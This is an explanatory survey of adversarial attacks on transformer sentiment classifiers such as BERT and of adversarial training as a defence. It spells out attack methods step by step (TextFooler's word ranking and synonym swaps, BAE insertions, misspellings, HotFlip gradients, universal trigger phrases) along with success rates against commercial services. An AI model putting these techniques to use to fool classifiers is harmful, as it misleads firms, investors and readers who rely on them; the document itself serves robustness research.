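# Adversarial training of transformer sentiment classifiers with embedding perturbations: methods, robustness and accuracy cost

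## Sentiment classifiers and the attacks they face

Sentiment classifiers label a text as expressing a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. Since about 2018, most have been transformers, neural networks that represent each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly update each list using all the others. They classify more than nine in ten film reviews correctly, but swapping a few words for near-synonyms can often reverse the output without a human reader noticing any change of opinion. Adversarial training, a well-known remedy, trains the model on inputs altered to make it fail. Searching for harmful alterations of real sentences is slow, so many researchers alter the lists of numbers instead, which takes far less computation. Published studies disagree about how much this protects the model and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary text.

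### From a review to a probability

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is among the models researchers attack most often, and its parts are typical. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes an encoder, a transformer in which every position in the text can draw on every other position, to its left and right. In the short review "a warm and quietly funny film", for example, the position for "funny" can draw on both "warm" and "film".

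A tokenizer first splits the review into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a special marker in front of the text. Common words stay whole, while rare or misspelt words break into fragments, so "funny" is probably one piece and "fnuny" several. The model then looks up each piece's embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. The embedding table holds about 23 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT adds a vector for the piece's position and another that distinguishes the first sentence from the second when the input is a pair. Embedding-space adversarial training adds a small shift to the embeddings before the first layer processes them.

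The vectors then pass through twelve layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one computed from a weighted mixture of all the vectors in the text, so the vector for "funny" depends on whether the word before it is "quietly" or "not". The final vector at the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole review. An output layer multiplies this vector by a small matrix of weights to produce two scores, one for each label.

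Suppose the scores are −0.7 for negative and 2.1 for positive. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the positive label a probability of 0.94. This probability depends only on the gap between the positive and negative scores, here 2.8. To change the label to negative, an attacker needs a rewording that pushes the gap below zero.

The weights come from two rounds of training. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the word pieces in many books and Wikipedia articles, and trained the model to predict them. Fine-tuning then adds the output layer, which has only 1,536 weights for two labels, and adjusts all the parameters on labelled reviews. It reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is about 0.06 if the true label is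 positive and about 2.9 if it is negative. Large language models can also classify sentiment, but most work on this kind of defence uses encoders of roughly BERT's size.

### The datasets

Studies repeatedly use four English datasets, each with two labels. SST-2 and MR contain single sentences from film reviews, while IMDB contains whole film reviews. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. The counts below for SST-2 and MR come from *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025), a benchmark of defences. The counts for IMDB and Yelp, and the average lengths for all four datasets, come from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack.

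| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6,920 | 1,821 | one sentence |
| MR | 8,530 | 1,066 | 20 words |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 words |
| Yelp | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 words |

GLUE, a collection of language tasks, includes a larger version of SST-2 with 67,000 training examples, some of which are labelled phrases cut from the sentences. Two papers that name "SST-2" may therefore have trained on very different amounts of text. On the GLUE version, Devlin and colleagues report a test accuracy of 93.5% for the base model and 94.9% for a model three times the size.

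An attacker who may change one word in ten can make more changes to longer texts, with two in an average MR sentence and about twenty in an average IMDB review.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example for text is an altered text on which the classifier's prediction changes although the true sentiment does not. Jin and colleagues put this formally. For a classifier *F*, an original text *x* and an altered text *x′*, they require

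$$F(x') \neq F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Sim}(x', x) \geq \tau,$$

where Sim is a computed measure of similarity between the two texts and τ is the lowest value allowed. The formula replaces the human reader with a similarity score, and a high score does not guarantee that the sentiment has survived. Jin and colleagues accordingly add conditions that only people can check: readers should give the altered text the same label as before, find that it means the same, and find it fluent.

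An adversarial example must preserve the original text's sentiment, meaning and fluency, and a small change can easily break one of these conditions. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tweet whose writer has been "dying for" an item of clothing that is too expensive "in little sizes". Replacing "expensive" with "cheap" changes the opinion, so a classifier would be right to change its output. Replacing "dying" with "laughing" destroys the meaning, and a spelling mistake spoils the fluency. Replacing "dying" with "craving" and "little" with "petite" meets all three conditions. Subedi and colleagues treat the tweet as positive, though a reader could fairly take it as a complaint about the price. The "true sentiment" of texts like this is a matter of judgement, so whether a changed version counts as an adversarial example depends on a label that readers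 may dispute.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes as each embedding changes. One backward pass is then enough to find the words the prediction depends on most. Jin and colleagues call choosing which words to attack trivial in this setting, and Subedi and colleagues use gradients this way against a BERT classifier they fine-tuned on tweets. Anyone can get this kind of access to a publicly released classifier by downloading it.

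A score-based attacker cannot see the model's weights but can submit texts and read the output probabilities. TextFooler is an attack of this kind and requires no knowledge of the architecture or training data. It cannot compute gradients, so it deletes words one at a time and measures how far the probability falls, which takes many queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries per MR sentence and 1,134 per IMDB review, enough that the operator of an online service might well notice.

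Some services return only the label, which makes attacks much harder. If replacing "warm" in the example review lowers the positive probability from 0.94 to 0.70, a score-based attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it, while an attacker who sees only labels gets "positive" both times. An attack is called white-box if the attacker has the model's weights and black-box otherwise, so a claim of "black-box robustness" may refer to either score-based or label-only attacks.

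### Who would want to do this

Firms use sentiment tools on online reviews to track what people think of their own and their competitors' products, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021). Subedi and colleagues also mention tracking political opinion and predicting stock prices. In each case, someone could benefit from a text that software scores differently from how people read it.

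The best-documented case involves listed companies and is milder than an adversarial attack in the strict sense. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the wording of American companies' regulatory filings. In 2011, two finance researchers, Loughran and McDonald, published a list of words that count as negative in financial writing, and trading algorithms began using it. Companies whose filings were often downloaded by machines then reduced their use of the listed words, but did not reduce their use of words that an older general-purpose dictionary marks as negative in the same way. This contrast makes the finding persuasive, because a run of good news should have reduced both sets of words. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits made smaller reductions, presumably because making their filings sound more positive is riskier for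 them. Cao and colleagues also report that Luke Ellis, chief executive of the hedge fund Man Group, received coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up.

They then repeated the test with BERT. After BERT's release in 2018, the share of sentences it rates as negative in the management discussion section of annual reports fell more at companies whose investors had more capacity for AI. There is less evidence for this second result, because the data run from 2016 to 2019 and leave out 2018, so "after" means a single year of filings. The companies were also writing new reports, so there is no original text to compare with, and nobody can verify that the underlying message stayed the same while the wording improved. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) adds that control in an experiment, by rewording transcripts of earnings calls while holding the figures constant and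 recording how a trained classifier's output changes.

The evidence on deliberate, financially motivated attacks comes from simulation. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that predict the direction of share prices from tweets and market data. Their attacker could only add one tweet, a copy of a genuine tweet with a single word replaced. In one case, changing "filled in" to "exercised in" turned the prediction from up to down. The optimised attacks changed 12% to 20% of the predictions that had been correct, compared with 5% to 12% for random changes. The attack added about $3,200 of losses over two years to a simulated $10,000 portfolio that followed one of the models. These results show a financial motive for such attacks, but they are weak evidence of how often one would work on a BERT classifier, because none of the three models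 was a transformer and all of them predicted prices rather than sentiment. A dishonest reviewer also has more control than this attacker, since he writes the whole text himself.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training texts small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even on the worst permitted alteration of each text:

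$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y_i\big)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, *n* for the number of training texts, *y*ᵢ for the correct label of the text *x*ᵢ, *L* for the loss and *f* for the classifier. *S*(*x*ᵢ) is the set of permitted versions of *x*ᵢ, including *x*ᵢ itself. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the defender. If *S*(*x*ᵢ) contains only *x*ᵢ, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

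The set *S* should be wide enough to include the changes a real attacker would make, but not so wide that it includes texts whose true sentiment differs from the original, because training would still give those texts the original label.

The method comes from work on images, where the inner maximum is comparatively easy to approximate. An image is a grid of brightness values, and adding a hundredth to some of them produces another valid image that looks the same. An algorithm can therefore follow the gradient in tiny steps and stop before the change becomes visible. This doesn't work for text, because a slight shift in the embedding of "funny" may raise the loss, but the result matches none of the 30,000 rows in the embedding table and so corresponds to no word. The smallest possible change to a text is a different letter or word, which a reader can see. Attacks on text therefore have to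 preserve meaning, since they can't be invisible.

Trying every alteration is also infeasible. If a 20-word sentence has ten acceptable replacements for each word, an attacker who changes exactly three words can produce 1.14 million variants. At that rate, the model would have to process nearly eight billion texts in every pass over the data to find the true worst case for all 6,920 training sentences of SST-2.

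Researchers get around this in two ways. Text-space adversarial training uses an attack algorithm to find bad alterations without trying them all, and trains on the resulting sentences. Embedding-space adversarial training doesn't require the input to be a sentence. It lets *S* contain every set of embeddings within a distance ε, the perturbation radius, of the original ones, so the gradient methods used for images work again inside that region. This saves computation but makes the training less relevant to real attacks, because the model trains on inputs that no attacker could type. Wang and Lin observe that researchers often blame this mismatch for the limited success of embedding-space methods.

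### Three measures of success

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 920 of the 1,000 reviews in a test set. An attacker then tries to alter each of the 920, and the classifier still labels 100 of them correctly.

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the model classifies correctly: 920 of 1,000, or 92%.
- Accuracy under attack is the share of all texts still correct after the attack: 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The 80 reviews that were wrong from the start count as failures.
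- Attack success rate is the share of initially correct texts that the attacker turns into errors: 820 of 920, or 89%.

Some papers divide the 820 by all 1,000 texts and report 82% for the same experiment. A reader can check which convention a paper follows if it reports clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate. Under the definition above, the success rate equals one minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. For one undefended model on SST-2, Wang and Lin report 93.36% clean accuracy, 6.59% accuracy under attack and a 92.94% success rate, which fits division by the initially correct texts. Dividing by all texts would have given 86.77%.

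Even with the convention settled, the attack success rate can make a less accurate model look more robust. If a second classifier labels only 800 of the 1,000 reviews correctly and keeps 100 of those correct under attack, the attack's success rate is 700 in 800, or 87.5%. That is slightly lower than the rate for the first classifier, although the second does no better under attack and makes 120 more mistakes on ordinary text.

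Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against an undefended BERT on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, from 90.9% to 13.6% on IMDB and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp, giving attack success rates of 87%, 85% and 93%. They also report 92.2% accuracy for BERT on the standard IMDB test set, 1.3 points higher than on the sample. Random sampling would account for a gap of that size, so a defence that appears to lower clean accuracy by a point on such a sample may not have lowered it at all.

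## How attack algorithms alter a review

TextFooler made BERT misclassify most MR sentences by changing only about one word in six. Random changes fool classifiers far less often. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, altered 10% of the words in film reviews at random, and fewer than 3% of the attempts fooled any of their three classifiers. Attack algorithms do better because they use information from the classifier to decide which words to change and what to put in their place.

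### The parts of an attack

An attack combines a goal, a set of allowed changes, constraints on the result and a search method. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, Yoo and Qi (2021) compare attacks by the last three of these.

- The goal is the output the attacker wants. With two labels this is the wrong one, though some attacks also require the classifier to give it a high probability.
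- The allowed changes may be synonyms, misspellings or extra words.
- The constraints discard results that a reader would reject, for example because a noun has replaced an adjective.
- The search determines which changes the attack tries, in what order, and which it keeps.

The success rate depends on all four. When Jin and colleagues turned off one of TextFooler's constraints, a check that the altered sentence resembles the original, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. The replacements also got worse. In a sentence about computer-animated faces, the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the attack without the check replaced it with "diction".

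### TextFooler on a six-word review

Take the review "a warm and quietly funny film" again, with its positive probability of 0.94. All the probabilities and similarity scores in this example are invented. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

$$I(w) = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

$X$ is the review, $X_{\setminus w}$ is the review without the word $w$, and $F_Y$ is the probability of the correct label.

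| Deleted word | Positive probability without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| warm | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| film | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| quietly | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The algorithm also scores "a" and "and" but then discards them as stop words, because replacing them usually breaks the grammar. If deleting a word changes the label, the algorithm adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. With two labels, this doubles the score but doesn't change the words' ranking.

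TextFooler starts with "funny" and looks for replacements in a table of word vectors. A score-based attacker can't see the classifier's embeddings, so these vectors come from a separate set, which Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted in 2016 to find synonyms better. Ordinary word vectors are unreliable for finding synonyms because words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same contexts and so get similar vectors. Li, Ji and colleagues note that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst". TextFooler takes up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to the original word is above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

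Suppose TextFooler finds "amusing", "humorous", "hilarious", "comical", "weird" and "joke". The part-of-speech filter removes "joke" because it is a noun. TextFooler puts each remaining word into the review and compares the result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into one vector. The version with "weird" falls below the similarity threshold, so TextFooler rejects it. The classifier gives the versions with "amusing", "humorous", "hilarious" and "comical" positive probabilities of 0.91, 0.89, 0.96 and 0.72. None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "comical", which gives the lowest positive probability, and moves on to "warm".

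Three replacements for "warm" pass the filters. In the altered review, "cosy" gives a positive probability of 0.64, "toasty" 0.46 and "tepid" 0.31, so either "toasty" or "tepid" changes the label to negative. TextFooler picks whichever of these two versions is more similar to the original review, regardless of their probabilities. If the encoder scores "toasty" at 0.90 and "tepid" at 0.87, the result is "a toasty and quietly comical film", which is odd but still favourable. If the scores are reversed, the result is "a tepid and quietly comical film". This also counts as a success because no filter tests sentiment, even though the opinion has arguably changed.

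The attack takes 14 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and seven for the replacements. In a real example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler edited a hostile review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". These edits changed the classifier's output from negative to positive. The classifier was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

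Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues picked words at random, but changed the same share of them and chose replacements in the same way, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack. Their prose and pseudocode describe the similarity check differently. In the prose, the attack compares each candidate sentence with the original, while in the pseudocode it uses the latest altered version for the comparison. Under the pseudocode's rule, a dozen changes that each look small could together take a long review far from the original.

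### Why a greedy search is usually enough

TextFooler's search is greedy: it settles each word before moving to the next and never goes back. It therefore tries only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a text. If a text has *m* replaceable words with *n* candidates each, there are (*n* + 1)^*m* versions, including the original, because each word can also stay unchanged. With 50 candidates for each of the four content words in the example review, there are 51⁴ versions, or about 6.8 million. The greedy search tests each candidate at most once, so after ranking the words it needs at most *mn* queries, which is 200 for this review.

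A greedy search can miss a combination of replacements that would change the label. Suppose that replacing either "warm" or "film" alone slightly raises the positive probability, but replacing both changes the label. The search rejects each replacement when it tries it alone, so it never finds the pair.

Other methods keep several altered versions of a review instead of one. Beam search carries forward the best few partly altered versions. Genetic search, which Alzantot and colleagues used on text in 2018, starts with a population of altered reviews and keeps the ones that lower the correct label's probability most. It then mixes words from two of them to produce new versions, and makes further random replacements. Particle-swarm search, which Zang and colleagues used in 2020, also works with a population, and moves each altered review towards its own best earlier version and the best version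 in the population.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports figures for one genetic and two greedy attacks on BERT. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 95.6% on Yelp and 90.9% on IMDB.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| Yelp | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
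| IMDB | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |

The genetic attack needed six to eight times as many queries as TextFooler and succeeded less often. The difference may not come from the search method alone, because the genetic attack also filters its replacements differently, and its IMDB result comes from only 50 reviews. The comparison still shows that greedy attacks leave little room for improvement. An attacker needs only one altered version of a review that fools the classifier, and many seem to fool an undefended one. If few versions fool a defended classifier, as may be the case, a failed greedy attack is weaker evidence that none exist.

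### Replacements that fit the sentence

TextFooler uses the same list of neighbours for a word wherever it appears, so if the word has several meanings, some replacements may fit the wrong one. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example of a restaurant with "poor" service, where a list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke". BAE and BERT-Attack instead take their replacements from a masked language model, usually BERT before fine-tuning. The model has learned to predict hidden words from the words around them, so its suggestions suit the sentence.

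BERT-Attack ranks words by replacing each one with the mask symbol and measuring how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. It then gives the language model the original, unmasked sentence and takes the most probable words at each position as candidate replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If "cat" were masked, the model could just as easily predict "dog", so leaving the word visible keeps the suggestions closer to the original meaning. The attack also needs only one pass through the language model to get candidates for the whole text. For a rare word that the tokenizer has split, the attack combines suggestions for the separate pieces and keeps the combinations that the language model scores as most likely.

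A replacement word that fits the sentence may still reverse the opinion. In "the food was good", a masked language model may well suggest "bad" for "good", since both words are equally natural there. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove known antonyms. BAE relies on the Universal Sentence Encoder, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, and on a part-of-speech filter. The part-of-speech filter does not exclude "bad", because it is an adjective like "good".

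BAE replaces a word by masking it and having a language model fill the gap. It can also insert a new word by adding a mask beside an existing one. Garg and Ramakrishnan compare the methods on the positive sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises". TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises". BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises" with replacement alone, and "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" with insertion alone. BERT classified all three as negative, even though the insertions included "lovely" and "pleasant".

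Insertion gives BAE much of its strength. On MR, BAE lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% by replacement alone, and to 19.2% by replacing a word and then inserting another beside it. TextFooler lowered it to 30.7%, and its result also fell between BAE's two on Amazon, Yelp and IMDB reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT resists the replacements because the classifier shares pre-trained weights with the language model that proposes them. BERT-Attack casts doubt on this explanation, since it also uses BERT to attack BERT and does better than TextFooler with replacements alone.

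### Misspelt words

An attacker can also misspell words instead of replacing them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepWordBug, which finds the most important words and then swaps two neighbouring letters, or replaces, deletes or inserts one. "Artist" may become "artsit" or "artst". The word-level classifiers of the time kept a fixed dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. A single wrong letter could therefore cause a word to be treated as unknown, even though a reader would barely notice the error.

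Gao and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which words to misspell. The simplest replaces each word in turn with the "unknown" symbol and measures how far the correct label's score falls. Another, designed for networks that read in order, compares the score for the text from a given word onward with the score for the same text without that word. They allowed a total edit distance of 30, or 30 letters if each edit replaces one. An LSTM's accuracy on Yelp fell from 95.9% to 37.8% with the first method and to 34.5% with the second, compared with 95.4% when the misspelled words were chosen randomly. The accuracy of a convolutional network that reads individual characters, and so doesn't rely on a dictionary of words, still fell from 95.3% to 42.8%.

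These results don't carry over directly to BERT, which receives "fnuny" as several word pieces instead of a single unknown-word token. The pieces' embeddings may have little to do with humour, but later layers can use the surrounding words to recover some of the meaning.

TextBugger combines misspellings with synonyms. For each important word it prepares five versions: one with a space inserted, one with a letter missing, one with two letters swapped, one with a lookalike or neighbouring character, and one of the word's near neighbours in a table of word vectors. "Foolish" may become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". It tries all five and keeps the version that lowers the correct label's probability most. Without access to the model's weights, it saves queries on long reviews by submitting each sentence separately and starting with the sentences that express the predicted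 sentiment most strongly.

Li, Ji and colleagues tested TextBugger against commercial sentiment services in 2018. On IMDB reviews, its success rate was 70.1% against Google's service, 97.1% against IBM's and 100% against Microsoft's and Amazon's. DeepWordBug's success rates on the same four services ranged from 34.5% to 68.1%. One successful attack on an offline classifier included changing "no" to "No". This edit probably had an effect because the embeddings treated the two forms as different words. It would not affect the uncased version of BERT, which converts its input to lower case. The companies told the researchers that they would fix the weaknesses, so the services have probably changed since.

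Published figures disagree on how much of a text TextBugger changes. Li, Ji and colleagues report that it changed between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words in the IMDB reviews they sent to online services and to one downloaded model. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which introduces a competing attack, reports that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average, and calls its success rate an overestimate. The tests behind the higher figure included emails and tweets, and the developers of a rival attack had a reason to emphasise it. Even so, the gap is so wide that TextBugger's success rate is hard to interpret without the share of words changed in the same experiment.

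### Attacks that use gradients

With the model's weights, an attacker can estimate the effect of every possible swap without trying any of them. HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced in the paper *HotFlip*, does this for single characters. It needs one forward pass, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradients. For whole words, the same estimate can be written in terms of embeddings:

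$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)\cdot \nabla_{e_a} L$$

The vectors *e* with subscripts *a* and *b* are the embeddings of the old and new words, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss at the old embedding. The estimated change in loss is large when the step from the old word to the new one points in a direction that raises the loss. Unlike embedding-space adversarial training, HotFlip must move to the embedding of a real word or character, which is often far away. The formula assumes the loss changes linearly, so its estimate becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

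To make several changes to a text, HotFlip uses beam search and recomputes the gradients after each change. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a character-level news topic classifier, changing at most 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even when the classifier had to give the wrong label a probability of 0.9. A greedy search did less well, especially at such high confidence, so the choice of search matters mainly when the attack must do more than change the label.

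HotFlip rarely succeeded against a word-level convolutional network trained for sentiment classification. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on SST, the film-review dataset from which SST-2 comes. They allowed one or two word replacements per sentence, each with the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. The attack succeeded on 41 sentences, 2% of those that the network had classified correctly. In one, a review that called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the network's prediction from negative to positive.

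TextFooler attacked the same type of network under looser limits and succeeded on 96% of correctly classified MR sentences, changing about three words per sentence. The datasets are similar, so the difference in success rate probably comes mostly from the limits. The same classifier can have a low attack success rate under strict limits and a high one under loose limits.

Gradients can also be used only to rank the words, while another method chooses the replacements. Yoo and Qi took this approach in A2T ("Attacking to Training"), whose attack they designed to be light enough to run repeatedly during training. The attack scores each word by adding up the absolute values in the gradient at its embedding, and averages the scores over the pieces if the tokenizer has split the word. The replacements come from the same kind of synonym vectors as TextFooler's. For the similarity check, A2T uses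 DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that needs a tenth of the memory of the Universal Sentence Encoder.

TextFooler took 17,268 seconds (nearly five hours) to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. Switching it to gradient-based word ranking, with no other changes, cut this to 8,760 seconds. The full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds.

A large gradient shows that a word matters, but not which replacement would change the prediction. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes this drawback but adds that an earlier comparison found gradient ranking about as effective as the alternatives, and faster. Gao and colleagues had found it much less effective. In their tests, misspelling the words with the largest gradients left an LSTM at 88.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 37.8% when they ranked words by substituting the "unknown" symbol. This is probably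 because their misspellings usually turn a word into that symbol, so the substitution test directly measures the effect of the edit. Deleting or masking a word doesn't directly measure the effect of replacing it with a synonym, so a synonym attack loses less by using gradients.

A 2025 attack on tweets by Subedi and colleagues combines gradient ranking with TextFooler's replacement method. It converts slang and misspelt words to standard forms before looking for synonyms. It attacks only negative tweets, and may stop once it has lowered the classifier's confidence, which is a weaker goal than changing the label.

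### One change for every review

The attacks so far start afresh with each text. A universal trigger is a short phrase that an attacker finds once and then adds to any review. The search minimises the average loss for the label the attacker wants:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(t;x),\,\hat{y})\big]$$

Here *t* is the trigger, *t*;*x* is the review with the trigger in front, and *ŷ* is the wrong label. The attacker needs the model's gradients to find the trigger, but anyone can then use it. Wallace and colleagues published the method in 2019, and one of their triggers for making a model classify positive reviews as negative was the meaningless phrase "zoning tapping fiennes".

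Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, reran the method on SST and tried to make the phrases more natural. They restricted the search to common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and penalised phrases that were improbable under the language model GPT-2. Their classifier labelled 91.0% of positive sentences correctly without a trigger, but only 8.6% with "sucks lifeless lifeless", a trigger from the original method. The new method's most effective triggers reduced accuracy to 4%, and its phrases included "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Phrases like "wondrously radiant vitality" reduced accuracy on negative sentences from 89.3% to 12.1%.

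The classifier is not as weak as it looks from these figures. A favourable review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" is no longer plainly favourable, so a negative label isn't clearly a mistake. Even "bad bad bad", which the researchers wrote by hand, reduced accuracy on positive sentences to 37.8%. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is better evidence of a fault because it contains no opinion, though any reader would notice the phrase.

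Rewriting rules can also be universal. Arockiaraj and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that generates paraphrases of a sentence until one changes the prediction or all that remain differ too much from the original. The method then extracts general rules from the successful paraphrases, such as replacing "what" before a noun with "which", and a person picks out the rules that look like real faults in the model. These rules are less likely than a string of insults to alter the review's opinion, and they show more directly what the model has failed to learn.

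### Success rates on undefended transformers

Yoo and Qi ran several attacks on the same BERT classifiers, so the attacks' success rates are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. PWWS, a greedy attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of related words. A variant of A2T keeps the original's ranking and filters but takes replacements from a masked language model.

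| Attack | Source of replacements | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5% | 82.1% | 67.9% |
| TextFooler | Word vectors | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| A2T variant | Masked language model | 76.6% | 37.7% | 47.1% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 60.5% | 52.6% | 37.8% |
| A2T | Word vectors | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% |

A2T and TextFooler use the same kind of synonyms, but TextFooler succeeds two to four times as often. Yoo and Qi attribute A2T's low rates to strict constraints, chosen to improve the quality of the altered texts. A2T's variant differs mainly in taking its replacements from a masked language model, which nearly doubles the success rate on all three datasets. This is further evidence against the idea that BERT resists words proposed by BERT. However, Yoo and Qi warn that a masked language model is more likely to produce a fluent sentence with a different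 meaning, so some of the gain may not be real.

Better pre-training offered little protection against these attacks. RoBERTa, a later encoder with BERT's design and much more pre-training, was more vulnerable than BERT to TextFooler on all three datasets, with attack success rates of 95.2% on IMDB, 94.4% on MR and 74.5% on Yelp. It was also more vulnerable to BAE, but somewhat less vulnerable to A2T.

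Comparisons between papers are much less reliable, even when the papers use the same attack. The rates below are all for TextFooler against an undefended BERT. The rates for Jin and colleagues and for Garg and Ramakrishnan are calculated from the accuracies they report before and after the attack.

| Study | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 87% | 85% | 93% |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | 64% | 62% | 72% |
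| Yoo and Qi | 92% | 85% | 56% |

TextFooler's highest and lowest success rates on Yelp, 93% and 56%, come from two studies of undefended models. The classifiers differ, since Yoo and Qi trained theirs on 30,000 of the 560,000 available Yelp reviews. They also ran TextFooler from a shared software library instead of the original code, and small differences in thresholds can change the results considerably. The gap between the two studies is as large as the effect a strong defence might have.

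## Checking that an altered sentence keeps its sentiment

Automatic filters let through many altered sentences that no longer express their original opinion, so published attack success rates count some correct classifications as errors. Researchers disagree about how many, largely because they have asked their human raters different questions.

### A valid and an invalid substitution

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes one attack on BERT that kept a review's sentiment and one that arguably did not. In the negative review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", replacing "film" with "films" changed the prediction to positive. The advice is the same, so BERT made a real mistake. In aPositive review, TextFooler replaced "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" with "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike",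 and the prediction changed to negative. "Baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms, so the new label is at least as defensible as the old one.

Morris and colleagues list four conditions that an attack may have to meet: the altered text keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, shares most of its characters with the original and doesn't look tampered with. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) test validity more narrowly, by whether people still give the text its original label. A text can pass this test and fail the others. For example, "motorbike" makes the review above nonsensical but doesn't turn its praise into criticism.

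### How the automatic checks fail

The replacement word "baffling" passed every filter in TextFooler. The first filter compares word vectors. Morris and colleagues report that its similarity threshold was 0.5 in the attack they tested, not 0.7. The lower threshold allows far more distant words.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how well such a threshold separates true synonyms from other words, mainly on news articles. It scored 0.98 against dictionary antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms of the wrong sense, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits and "urge" does not, although both are synonyms of "recommend". Sentiment words are a further difficulty because the adjustment that pushes antonyms apart in these vectors probably never separated pairs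 such as "riveting" and "baffling", which are not listed as opposites.

Sentence encoders are worse at detecting reversals of meaning. When Chiang and Lee replaced one to ten words per text, antonyms lowered the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score no more than synonyms did. Even replacements with random common words left the score at roughly 0.80 or higher, and many attacks set their minimum similarity score at about 0.85 or lower. Most encoders have not been trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

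TextFooler also applies this check loosely. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that it compares each new version of a text with the previous one, as the published pseudocode specifies. When they compared each version with the original text instead and kept the same threshold, TextFooler's success rate against BERT on short Yelp reviews fell from 90% to 49%.

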